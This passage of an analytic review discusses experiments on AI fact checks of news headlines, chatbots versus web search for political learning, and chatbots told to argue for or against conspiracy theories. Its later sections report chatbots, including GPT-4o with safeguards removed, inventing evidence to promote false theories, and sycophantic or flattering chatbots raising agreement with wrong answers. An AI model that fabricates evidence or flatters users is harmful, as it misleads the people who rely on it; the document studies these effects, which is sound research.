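An average effect near zero can result from large effects that cancel out, so DeVerna and colleagues compared the forced and control groups separately for each combination of headline truth and ChatGPT verdict. In the forced group, belief was 12.75 points lower for true headlines that ChatGPT had called false and 9.12 points higher for false headlines that it was unsure about. The other differences in belief were not significant.

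The supplement gives estimates for all five combinations. They are adjusted for age and education, so they differ slightly from those two figures. Multiplying each change by the share of headlines it applies to shows how much each combination contributed to the 4.5 points.

| Headlines | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief, in points | Contribution to the difference score |
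|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| True | False | 4 | −12.0 | −2.4 |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.8 | −1.0 |
| False | False | 18 | +2.9 | −2.6 |

ChatGPT correctly debunked 18 of the 20 false headlines, but participants who read those debunkings believed the headlines slightly more than participants who hadn't, by 2.9 points (bottom row). This increase is statistically significant in one analysis in the supplement, but that analysis seems to ignore that each person answered many questions. In the regression that accounts for this, the same increase has a standard error of 3.0, so it is probably noise. Even so, the correct debunkings did not produce the expected drop in false belief.

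One reason may be that the fact checks contained little that readers couldn't see for themselves. Many of the false headlines came from satirical websites. One was about Donald Trump threatening to sue the Founding Fathers, and ChatGPT pointed out that they are dead. ChatGPT was judging these claims by their plausibility, much as the participants were. Anyone who still believed such a headline had already missed or dismissed the obvious objection.

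The four wrong "False" verdicts on true headlines mattered more, because they contradicted plausible claims. One of these headlines reported that Digital World Acquisition Corp had asked its shareholders for more time to merge with Trump's media company. ChatGPT answered that it was not aware of any such company and treated this as evidence against the story, and some readers accepted the verdict.

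### What "unsure" was worth

Participants could have learned more from ChatGPT's answers than they did. ChatGPT was unsure about 15 headlines, and 13 of those (87%) were true. A reader who believed every headline that ChatGPT didn't call false would have accepted 16 of the 20 true headlines and 2 of the 20 false ones, for an H of 80%, an F of 10% and a d′ of about 2.1. That is twice the sensitivity participants showed without help. A reader who believed only the headlines that ChatGPT called true would have had an H of 15% and an F of zero, and would have been right only slightly more often than by guessing.

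So the same assistant can look good or bad depending on how one counts its "unsure" answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the control and forced groups and counted "unsure" as wrong, which makes ChatGPT right on only about half of the headlines. If we instead rank its verdicts from "False" through "Unsure" to "True", its AUC is 86%, against about 76% for someone with the control group's d′.

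Participants had no way to notice that "unsure" went with true headlines, because they saw the headlines one at a time in random order and nobody told them which answers had been right. The wording didn't help either, since ChatGPT told readers to check credible sources after true and false claims alike. "Unsure" and "false" answers also sometimes differed little, as two true headlines show. For one, ChatGPT wrote that it was not aware of a recent cancellation of student debt, and the researchers coded this as "Unsure". For the other, it wrote that, as of its 2021 knowledge cutoff, Trump had made no recent public statements about pardoning Capitol rioters, and they coded this as "False".

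The pattern also came from the choice of headlines. All 20 true ones dated from August and September 2022, after the model's training data ended, while most of the false ones whose dates are known were from 2019 to 2021. ChatGPT tended to answer "unsure" about new headlines, and in this set those happened to be the true ones. If the researchers had used fresh rumours instead, ChatGPT would presumably have answered "unsure" to many of those too. DeVerna and colleagues call this the "breaking news problem".

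When the researchers put the original question to GPT-3.5 again in 2024, through OpenAI's API, the pattern largely disappeared. The model was unsure about 19 of the true headlines and 12 of the false ones. A reader who had learned to believe every headline the model didn't call false would have accepted all the true headlines but also 60% of the false ones.

When the researchers made GPT-3.5 choose between "True" and "False", with no option to express uncertainty, its judgments didn't improve much. It accepted 7 of the 20 true headlines and 2 of the false ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.9 and a c of about 0.8. It was then no better than the participants at telling these headlines apart, and far more skeptical.

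The evidence that "unsure" answers raised belief in false headlines is weaker than the evidence that wrong "False" verdicts lowered belief, because it comes from only two headlines. One claimed that a Trump voter wanted the restaurant chain Taco Bell shut down for being too Mexican, and ChatGPT began its answer by conceding that a person with racist views might want this. Explaining how a claim could be true may well make it more believable, but we can't tell from two headlines whether uncertainty in general has this effect.

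### Why the human fact checks worked

Human fact checks increased belief in true headlines by 15.6 points and hardly changed belief in false ones. The estimates suggest that this was mostly due to greater sensitivity (d′ rose from 1.0 to 1.6) rather than reduced skepticism. If participants had kept their original d′ and only lowered their threshold until they believed 85% of true headlines, they would also have believed about half of the false ones, but they believed 28%. The threshold did fall, from about 0 to −0.2. If it had not moved and d′ had still risen to 1.6, participants would have believed about 79% of true headlines and 21% of false ones.

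However, this is a gain in aided judgement. Each human fact check opened by correctly stating whether the claim was true or false, so anyone who copied these verdicts would have scored perfectly. Participants fell far short of that, and the shortfall needs explaining.

Participants followed the two kinds of verdict at very different rates. The fact checks led them to believe about half of the true headlines they would otherwise have doubted (15.6 of 31 points), but to doubt only about one in twelve of the false headlines they would otherwise have believed (2.4 of 30 points). The simple model of adoption in the previous section assumes equal rates, so it would fit these readers badly.

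Part of this gap may come from people who weren't reading. The attention check was a headline stating that the sky is yellow, to which participants had been told to answer "Yes". It therefore removed people who clicked "No" on everything but kept those who clicked "Yes" on everything. More than half of the people in every belief condition failed. If a fifth of those who remained were answering "Yes" throughout (a made-up figure), only 10 of the 30 points of false belief would have been open to correction, and the human checks would have removed about a quarter of those 10. That is still well below the rate for true headlines.

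The human fact checks differed from ChatGPT's in more than their source, so the comparison doesn't show that humans are better than AI at fact-checking. The human checks were always right and always gave a clear verdict. They also described the publisher, telling readers that CNN or Fox News was reputable or that a site published satire. ChatGPT's answers did none of this reliably. The forced and human conditions differed by about 23 points in their effect on discernment, and roughly three-quarters of that gap came from true headlines, on which ChatGPT seldom gave a definite answer.

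The human condition also ran a year or more after the others. The researchers added it at the request of reviewers and collected its data between March and June 2024, without a new control group. Its participants had had longer to hear about the events of 2022, such as Trump's promise to pardon Capitol rioters. Some of the 18-point gain could therefore be ordinary knowledge of the news, although it's hard to see how that could account for most of it.

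Another difference was that participants in the AI conditions knew that the fact checks came from ChatGPT, but this probably matters little. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) labelled fact checks as written by people or as AI-assisted in three experiments with 3,978 participants, and found that those labelled AI-assisted still increased truth discernment. Similarly, DeVerna and colleagues found that the forced checks improved discernment no more for people with warmer attitudes toward AI than for people with cooler ones.

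### People who chose to look

An earlier version of the paper, *Fact-checking information generated by a large language model can decrease news discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), found that participants in the optional condition were 29.5 points more likely to believe false headlines when they chose to see ChatGPT's answer than when they declined it. For true headlines the gap was only 1.5 points. The later version splits the headlines by ChatGPT's verdict, and the gap is 29 points even for false headlines that ChatGPT correctly called false.

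This comparison does not show that consulting ChatGPT makes people gullible. The researchers did not randomly assign who looked at which answer, and they warn that the comparison is not causal. It largely compares the roughly half of participants who asked for nearly every fact check (37 of 40 on average) with the other half, who asked for only a few.

The randomised part of the experiment gives good reason to reject the causal reading. Participants in the optional belief condition looked at 54% of the fact checks on average. If looking had raised belief in false headlines by 29 points, belief in those headlines should have been about 16 points higher in this condition than in the control group. The actual difference was about half a point, with a standard error of three points. The forced condition, where everyone saw the same answers, shows no effect of that size either.

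DeVerna and colleagues suggest that people had often made up their minds before looking at the fact checks, and wanted to confirm what they believed or see whether the AI would get it wrong. Another possible explanation is that some participants clicked "Yes" to everything. The offer of a fact check and the question about belief both had "Yes" and "No" as answers, so these participants would have requested every fact check and said they believed every headline.

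An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that people who decline the fact checks believe 15% of false headlines and 67% of true ones, and that 35% of those who accept them click "Yes" to every question while the rest judge exactly as the decliners do. The accepters would then believe 30 percentage points more of the false headlines than the decliners, but only about 12 points more of the true ones, even though ChatGPT influenced no one. The sharing results fit this explanation quite well, since participants who looked at the fact checks were 29 to 39 points more willing to share every type of headline, whatever ChatGPT had answered.

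It can't be the full explanation, though. Participants who looked were 17 points *less* likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT wrongly called false. This drop is similar to the one in the forced condition, so some of those who looked were evidently reading and following the answers.

Comparing everyone in the forced condition with the control group measures how the fact checks affect people who see them. Comparing everyone in the optional condition with the control group measures the effect of a platform offering them, and here there was no detectable effect. Comparing people who chose to look at the fact checks with those who declined measures neither effect, and the same problem affects any study of people who request fact checks, as users do on X.

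### What a better assistant changes

He and colleagues' studies of GPT-5.1 chatbots come closest to a repeat with a newer model. We can estimate the net effect on discernment by combining the changes in trust from the previous section with the chatbots' accuracy. Even if we assume that both chatbots were only as accurate as the worse one, and count every answer that wasn't correct as wrong, the gap between trust in true and false headlines still grew by about 1.1 points on the five-point scale in the first study and 1.3 in the second.

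That is a large improvement on DeVerna and colleagues' null result, probably mainly because the answers were better. The designs also differed. Participants in the newer experiments had to ask the chatbot at least one question about each headline, and could ask as many as they liked. The chatbots had to begin each answer with a verdict and cite their sources. They were also told to use fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. The false headlines came from sites of that kind, so the task was often closer to finding a published verdict than to assessing a new rumour.

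The gain is also harder to interpret than a change in yes-or-no answers. Because the studies had no group without a chatbot, some of the shift may reflect what participants thought the researchers expected. Some may also come from people using the ends of the scale more. Aided sensitivity very likely improved, given such large shifts and accurate verdicts on the screen, but He and colleagues did not report an AUC or d′ that would show by how much.

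A better assistant may also help some people more than others. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes an experiment in which people in two countries saw true and false posts with an AI fact check, a human fact check, or none. The AI fact checks worked mostly for progressives.

The finding that AI fact checks don't improve discernment should therefore be read as applying to GPT-3.5 and its vague answers about recent news. DeVerna and colleagues' results for human fact checks support this reading, since clear and correct verdicts improved the judgement of participants who saw them a good deal.

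The harm from wrong verdicts carries over to newer models. Readers believed true headlines less when GPT-3.5 called them false, and trusted them less when GPT-5.1 did. GPT-3.5 wrongly called a fifth of the true headlines false, and each error lowered belief by 12.75 points, which took about 2.6 points off average belief in true news. A more accurate assistant that made this error on one true headline in twenty would take off about 0.6 points if each error did the same damage. Each error might do more damage, however, if people come to trust the assistant because it is usually right.

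Readers also still fail to make full use of good advice. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, including this one and others on skin cancer, deepfakes and hotel reviews. When people's own judgement conflicted with the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases when it was right and in 20% when it was wrong. Treating these as hit and false-alarm rates gives an advice discrimination score of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take either. In all ten datasets, accuracy was higher, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, when a person and the AI judged independently and a second person settled any disagreement. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases. A newspaper might be able to provide one, but someone scrolling alone cannot.

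The effect of uncertain answers is unsettled. "Unsure" raised belief in false headlines in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, while "Unverifiable" lowered trust in them in both of He and colleagues' studies. The first result comes from two odd headlines and rambling answers about what might be true. The second comes from one-word verdicts by a chatbot that had just searched the web, so its failure to find support was better evidence against a claim. Web search should make uncertain answers less common, but it can't eliminate them for stories that nobody has yet confirmed or debunked. Even the curated evidence databases recommended in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* need continuous updating for the same reason.

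## Researching political facts with a chatbot or a search engine

DeVerna and colleagues showed fact checks to people who mostly hadn't looked for them. Many chatbot users instead ask about a subject they want to learn about, as they would with a search engine. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested what people learn this way in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

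Researchers first surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the general election of July 2024. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had recently asked one about politics or current affairs, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. When the researchers asked which sources people had used to follow politics, only 9% named chatbots. Of the people who had used chatbots for political information, 87% thought the answers were accurate.

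The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. In the first, 1,147 participants rated statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). They researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, for nine or ten minutes each, and then rated the statements again. Some used a search engine, and others used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral.

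The full list had eight true and eight false statements on each topic. One true statement was that imprisoning an offender costs about as much as sending a pupil to Eton College, and one false statement was that the prison population had tripled in ten years.

### How research changed belief

On the topics they researched, participants came to believe true statements more and false statements less. A shift in response bias alone can't explain this, because it would move belief in both true and false statements in the same direction.

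The two topics that each participant didn't research show how much ratings change for other reasons. People may read more carefully the second time, guess what the researchers hope to find, or grow tired and suspicious. These changes should affect all four topics, so Luettgau and colleagues subtracted the change on the other topics from the change on the researched ones. If G is average agreement with true statements minus average agreement with false ones, the effect of research is:

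(G after − G before, researched topics) − (G after − G before, other topics)

The estimate was 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.32. It comes from an ordered logistic model, which, like signal detection theory, assumes an underlying scale of agreement. Six cut-offs divide this scale into the seven ratings. The estimate is a shift on the underlying scale, not in rating points, and it multiplies the odds of a rating above any given cut-off by about 1.3.

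The overall gap between true and false statements was 0.67 in the model and about one point in the ratings, so research widened this gap by roughly 0.4 rating points. Dividing the model's coefficients by about 1.7 gives an approximate d′. Participants' average d′ on these statements was only about 0.4, and research added about 0.15, which would raise the AUC by about four percentage points.

The model also accounts for response bias better than a simple difference score does. It includes a term for each participant's general tendency to agree and another for any overall rise or fall in agreement on the researched topics.

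However, the gap between ratings of true and false statements can also widen because participants start using the ends of the scale more, without any gain in sensitivity. Ratings on the topics they didn't research would reveal this if participants changed how they used the scale throughout, but not if they only became more confident about what they had just looked up. An AUC calculated from the ratings would be a better check. Still, the most likely explanation is that participants learned something, since they had seen the statements before their research and could look for the answers.

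Some of the truth labels are also doubtful. Luettgau and colleagues count it as true that renewables provide half of UK energy, but half is roughly their share of electricity, and their share of all energy is much smaller. They count it as false that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates, although some researchers did claim this. A participant who learned the facts about such a statement would lose marks. If one label in ten were wrong, the measured effect of research and any measured difference between chatbots and search would both be a fifth smaller than the real ones.

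Research also changed participants' opinions. On the topics they had researched, they agreed more with progressive views and less with conservative ones, by 0.23 in the same units, and the shift was about the same with chatbots and search. This shift probably explains little of the improvement in discernment. It could have looked like better discernment if the true statements had mostly suited progressives, but the researchers took those statements from think tanks with differing politics. Several suit conservatives, such as one putting the cost of reaching net zero by 2030 at more than £300 billion.

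### Did chatbots do as well as search?

The effect of research was 0.02 larger with chatbots than with search, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The pattern was similar for all three models. A statistical model that ignored which tool people had used predicted the ratings as well as one that included it. Chatbot users also finished sooner, averaging 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8 for search users.

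Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots increased political knowledge to the same extent as search, which is a little stronger than their data allow. They had decided in advance to treat differences between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. Showing equivalence would require the whole interval to fall within that range, but it extends past both ends. The data are compatible with chatbots being less effective than search by up to a third of the average effect of research, or more effective by up to half of it. Even if the estimate had been exactly zero, the researchers would have needed roughly five times as many participants to show equivalence.

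The trial gives good reason to reject the fear that chatbots would leave people worse informed than they were before. The UK AI Security Institute concludes in its public summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, that concerns about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. It also notes that the trials covered short sessions in one country and that newer models may behave differently.

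Taylor and Richey found similar results in the United States. *AI chatbots and political learning* reports their two preregistered experiments with nationally representative samples, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or no outside help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and were confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ substantively from Google users on either measure. ChatGPT's one advantage was that people who engaged directly with it understood the material they had researched better.

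However, groups with the same average accuracy can make different errors. *The Decision to Verify* cites an experiment by Si and colleagues (2024) in which people checked claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or passages from Wikipedia. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. The ChatGPT users were faster but did worse when ChatGPT was wrong. Luettgau and colleagues didn't separate cases where their chatbots were right from cases where they were wrong, so the same thing could have happened in their trial.

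### How demanding a comparison is search?

A chatbot that performs as well as a search engine is an achievement only if searching helps people judge what is true. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked people to search online to judge whether news articles were true. Across five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false articles. *The Decision to Verify* reports that it increased the probability of rating a false or misleading article as true by 18–22%.

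The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. When a false story is new, few reliable outlets have written about it, so a search for its key phrases may mostly turn up sites that repeat it. Aslett and colleagues also found that searching raised belief in true stories from low-quality sources, so it seems to have made people more credulous about news from those sources, whether true or false.

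In other settings, searching makes people more doubtful. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people who had watched misleading videos rated them 2.2 on a credibility index before searching the internet and 1.9 afterwards. The study had no accurate videos for comparison, so we can't tell whether these people had become more discerning or only more suspicious.

Search was a reasonably demanding comparison in the British trial because it clearly helped. If chatbots and search differed by only 0.02 and the average effect was 0.26, search alone must have improved beliefs by about 0.25 relative to the topics people didn't research. Without those unresearched topics for comparison, the near-zero difference between chatbots and search could also have meant that neither helped.

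The subject matter probably explains much of the contrast with Aslett and colleagues' results. Official statistics and years of reporting cover British prisons, migration and energy, so a search is likely to find reliable pages. The British result may therefore not hold for breaking news, where a chatbot that did no better than search could do as much harm as search did in Aslett and colleagues' experiments.

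Chatbots and search engines have also become more alike since 2024. Luettgau and colleagues note that newer chatbots can usually search the web, and that most search engines now offer AI features such as summaries. A chatbot that searches the web has more up-to-date information than the ones they tested, but it can draw on the low-quality pages that misled Aslett and colleagues' participants.

### Chatbots told to flatter or persuade

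In a second study, with 1,711 participants, Luettgau and colleagues tested whether people would learn less from a chatbot prompted to be sycophantic or persuasive. Everyone used GPT-4o, but only some participants got a version with one of these prompts.

The sycophantic version received the user's answers to ten political opinion questions on the topic, along with instructions to defer to the user and say what the user wanted to hear. The persuasive version argued for one randomly chosen side. Neither prompt detectably changed what people learned (estimate 0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12).

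Sycophancy and persuasion may still be harmful, because the prompts left the chatbot free to be accurate. The persuasive prompt told it to use only true information and not to deceive. The sycophantic version was given the policies the user favoured, but not which of the false statements they believed. If a user asked how many people were in prison, the chatbot had little opinion to flatter, and a correct answer would usually have been the easiest to give. A chatbot told to argue for falsehoods could do much more damage.

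The researchers' main measure, the gap between belief in true and false claims, could also miss the most likely effect of flattery, which is greater myside bias. That bias can grow without changing the gap.

Their measure of political opinion has a similar limitation. They compared agreement with progressive and conservative views across all participants, so if a chatbot pushed left-leaning users left and right-leaning users right, the shifts would tend to cancel out. They also counted how often people switched sides, but that count misses people whose existing views harden. To detect this effect, they would need to analyse the statements that fit each user's politics separately from those that don't.

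### BallotBot and the official voter guide

A chatbot can have a clearer advantage when the alternative is a long document. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 California voters shortly before the November 2024 election, when the state voted on a higher minimum wage, rent control and tougher criminal charges. Participants answered five multiple-choice questions about one of these measures, earning 20 cents for each correct answer. Half could consult the relevant pages of the official voter guide, and half could use BallotBot, a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini that drew its answers from the same guide.

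Two of the questions were basic, with answers near the start of the guide, and three required reading further. The BallotBot figures below are the guide group's averages plus the researchers' estimated effects.

| Measure | Voter guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82% | 81% |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 76% | 89% |
| Time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 61 seconds |
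| Overconfidence on in-depth questions | 25% | 11% |
| Correct a week later, without either source | 66% | 66% |

BallotBot helped only where the answer was hard to find, which suggests that its advantage came from locating information. More than a third of participants' messages were quiz questions pasted into the chat. BallotBot improved people's answers while they were using it, but the gain had disappeared a week later when they had to answer without help.

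Ash and colleagues count people as overconfident when they are highly certain of a wrong answer, and they conclude that BallotBot made people better at judging their own performance. Their figures suggest a simpler explanation. The share of wrong answers to in-depth questions fell from 24% to 11%, a drop of 56%, while overconfidence fell by 55%. Average confidence barely changed. BallotBot users seem to have made fewer confident mistakes because they made fewer mistakes, and there is little sign that they became less sure of the mistakes that remained. (The guide group's overconfidence is slightly higher than its error rate, so the two figures can't be shares of exactly the same thing, and the comparison is approximate.)

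The result may also depend on the quality of the source. BallotBot drew on a single official document that contained the answers to the quiz. A general chatbot answering questions about a disputed rumour doesn't have that advantage. Like other multiple-choice tests, the quiz can't separate discernment from response bias.

### Feeling better informed

Confidence can also grow without a matching gain in knowledge. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) describe a preregistered experiment with 894 people in the United States and India. They report that people who got political news through a chatbot felt more confident and better informed than people who got the same content as a list, but were worse at discerning misinformation.

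The detailed results in the supplement to the original study, Jaidka and Furniturewala's *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News*, support the first half of that account much better than the second. Participants received articles found by either GPT-4o or Google News, as a plain list or through a chatbot that discussed them. The table compares three of these four combinations with the fourth, apparently the Google News list. The units are roughly standard deviations, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

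| Format | Confidence | Knowledge gain | Misinformation discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o news, list | +0.01 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4o news, chatbot | +0.19* | +0.41* | −0.19* |
| Google News, chatbot | +0.18* | +0.33* | −0.06 |

Both chatbots raised confidence and reported knowledge, but the GPT-4o list raised neither, so the conversation itself probably made people feel better informed. A fair test of discernment compares a chatbot with a list from the same news source. That difference was only about −0.05 for GPT-4o news and −0.06 (standard error about 0.09) for Google News. The one significant result comes from a comparison in which both the format and the news source changed, and most of that gap was already there in the list.

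Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. One table in the supplement labels the outcome "susceptibility" to misinformation, which would make a negative number an improvement, but another labels what appears to be the same outcome "discernment". *The News with ChatGPT*, apparently an earlier version of the study with 921 participants, reports lower discernment with GPT-4o, with the largest decline among participants who weren't men. But if higher scores mean better discernment in the later tables, the decline with GPT-4o was among men (about −0.33), and women's scores rose slightly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that chatbots harm discernment.

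Other studies support the concern about confidence. *The Decision to Verify* cites work by Mayerhofer and colleagues (2025), in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident than others even when their accuracy was low. Several explained that the chatbot's answers "sounded reasonable". Science News' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports a study in which people who googled a subject learned it more deeply than people who relied on AI summaries.

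### When people have both

Most experiments give people either a chatbot or a search engine, but in everyday life they can use both. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation interviewed 53 regular chatbot users in India and the United States for *Chatbots for News* (2026). Most switched between chatbots, search engines, news sites and official sources. Users who do this could in principle catch a chatbot's errors by checking other sources.

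In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. Each page showed an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 and a button that opened a Google search. The chatbot answered three of the questions correctly and gave plausible wrong answers to the other three. For the mirror question, the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins and the wrong one was Asian elephants. A browser extension recorded the pages that participants visited.

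Participants still relied on some wrong answers even though they could easily search. Whether they checked an answer depended mostly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some checked everything, others checked nothing, and few seem to have saved the effort for doubtful answers, as a good checker would.

Half the participants used a friendlier version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. They agreed with the wrong answers more often than those who used the neutral version.

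People who consulted a second AI source were more accurate, but people who did more ordinary web searching were not. The researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to check, so the people who consulted another AI may already have been more capable. The questions also put web search at a disadvantage. The researchers took each wrong answer from the most common misleading results, so people who searched would often have found the same mistake again, just as searching for a fresh rumour can turn up more copies of it.

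Participants could also follow the links in the chatbot's answers, and the researchers had checked that these worked. Those links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages participants opened.

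## Chatbots told to argue for or against conspiracy theories

Experimenters often can't control which claims an ordinary chatbot gets right. Researchers who study conspiracy theories have avoided this problem by telling a chatbot which side to argue, so they can compare how people respond when it is right and when it is wrong.

This research began with a chatbot that argued only against conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the chatbot about something else, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. On a 100-point scale, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group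 in the first study and by 12.3 points more in the second. Two months later, belief among participants in the first study had not recovered.

Those figures predate a correction. In June 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about problems with the paper's public dataset and inconsistent screening of participants, as Retraction Watch reported in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September the researchers published a corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in which they still report a reduction of about 20% that lasts two months. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist, told Retraction Watch that he and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the results in two experiments.

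Nearly all the theories were false, so the drop in belief could reflect either better discernment or more skepticism. To tell which, we'd need to know how belief in true conspiracies changed.

In 1.2% of cases (about 26 people), participants named a theory that was unambiguously true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Belief in these theories rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, but the 95% interval ran from −39 to +52, which is too wide to support any conclusion. Costello and colleagues also report that this effect differed significantly from the effect on other theories, by 20.6 points, with an interval from 8 to 33. The second interval is oddly narrow, because a comparison involving the same 26 people should be at least as uncertain as the estimate for those people alone. The two calculations probably rest on different assumptions.

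Even a precise result would be ambiguous, because if GPT-4 Turbo simply conceded that MK Ultra had happened, the result would reflect the chatbot's knowledge rather than the participants' judgement. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims from the chatbot as true, so it was generally accurate. The experiments therefore show that people follow a persuasive chatbot when it is right, but not whether they would also follow one that is wrong.

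### Arguing both sides

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a chatbot arguing for a theory was nearly always defending a false claim.

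Comparing the two conditions tests advice discrimination. Let U be the average rise in belief when the chatbot argues for a theory, and D the average fall when it argues against one. Then U + D measures how readily people follow the chatbot in general, and D − U measures how much more they follow it when it is right.

The first study used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Unlike Luettgau and colleagues' persuasive chatbot, it was allowed to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between the two changes was not significant (p = .23), and its 95% interval runs from an advantage of about one point for debunking to about four points for promoting. The table gives the results for this chatbot and most of the others, and its last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

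| Chatbot | Rise when arguing for (U) | Fall when arguing against (D) | U + D | D − U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26 | −2 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 25 | +1 |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 16 | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40 | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 41 | +9 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 39 | −2 |

Unless the chatbot was instructed to be truthful, it shifted participants' beliefs about as much, on average, when it was wrong as when it was right. OpenAI's usual safeguards made little difference, because standard GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to. One participant was unsure whether the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence, this person's belief in the theory rose from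 49 to 99.

Participants gave little sign of noticing the false evidence. When standard GPT-4o promoted a conspiracy theory, 22.8% of its checkable supporting claims were false, compared with 4.5% when it debunked one. Yet participants rated the promoting chatbot as no more biased than the debunking one, and its arguments as stronger.

Participants also came to trust AI more after it had misled them. In the first study, trust rose by 0.52 on a seven-point scale after promotion and by 0.37 after debunking. This difference is small, the comparison was unplanned (p = .028), and the difference was not significant with standard GPT-4o. Costello and colleagues report higher ratings for the debunking chatbots across all four studies combined, but state the opposite in their discussion. Either the later studies reversed the pattern or there is a sign error.

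People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, with each standard deviation of trust adding 5.4 points to U + D. This matches the finding in *The Decision to Verify* that trust helps people when a chatbot is right and hurts them when it is wrong. Frequent users of AI moved less, while political views, age and religiosity made no reliable difference.

The result doesn't establish that people have no advice discrimination at all. Each participant heard only one side, so the studies show only an average, and some people may see through bad arguments while others are drawn to them. The researchers also chose people who were unsure. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that users catch an assistant's errors mostly by comparing its answers with what they already believe. If so, these participants had fewer firm beliefs to check the answers against than most people do.

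The lack of a control group also makes the finding that promotion and debunking work equally well less secure than the finding that both work. If people's ratings drifted down by a point when they rated a theory a second time, whatever they had talked about, the true effects in the first study would be a rise of 14.6 and a fall of 11.1. U + D would not change, but D − U would go from −1.5 to −3.5. Costello and colleagues left out a control group because earlier control participants had barely changed their minds, so the error is probably small.

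### Signs of an advantage for the truth

Large changes of mind were more common after debunking than after promotion, a difference that averages can hide. In the first study, 16% of participants moved 40 points or more toward the chatbot's side after debunking, compared with 7% after promotion. The later studies found the same pattern. Promotion more often persuaded people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon the theory almost entirely. We would expect this if there is sometimes a decisive argument for the truth but not for a falsehood.

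Part of that gap, however, comes from the scale, because participants who started above 60 couldn't rise by 40 points and those who started below 40 couldn't fall by 40. Starting ratings averaged 55, and the published effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 11. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, about a third of participants had no room for a rise that large, but only about a tenth had no room for a fall that large. Among participants who had room, the shares who moved that far would be roughly 18% after debunking and 10% after promotion, a smaller gap that still favors debunking.

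The false beliefs were also easy to correct. After a chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants read that it had probably given them false information, and a new chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. The participant who had become almost certain that chemtrails were real ended with a belief rating of 10.

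This shows that the beliefs could be changed, but it is weak evidence of discernment, because people had again followed a chatbot. This one was right and came with a warning about the first. Even after the correction, people remained about 6 points more inclined to believe the theory than those who had heard only the case against it, whose belief fell 12.1 points. With standard GPT-4o, the gap was about 10 points. The remaining belief may be partly due to the second chatbot rebutting particular claims rather than the theory as a whole. Outside an experiment, people would rarely get such a quick and thorough correction.

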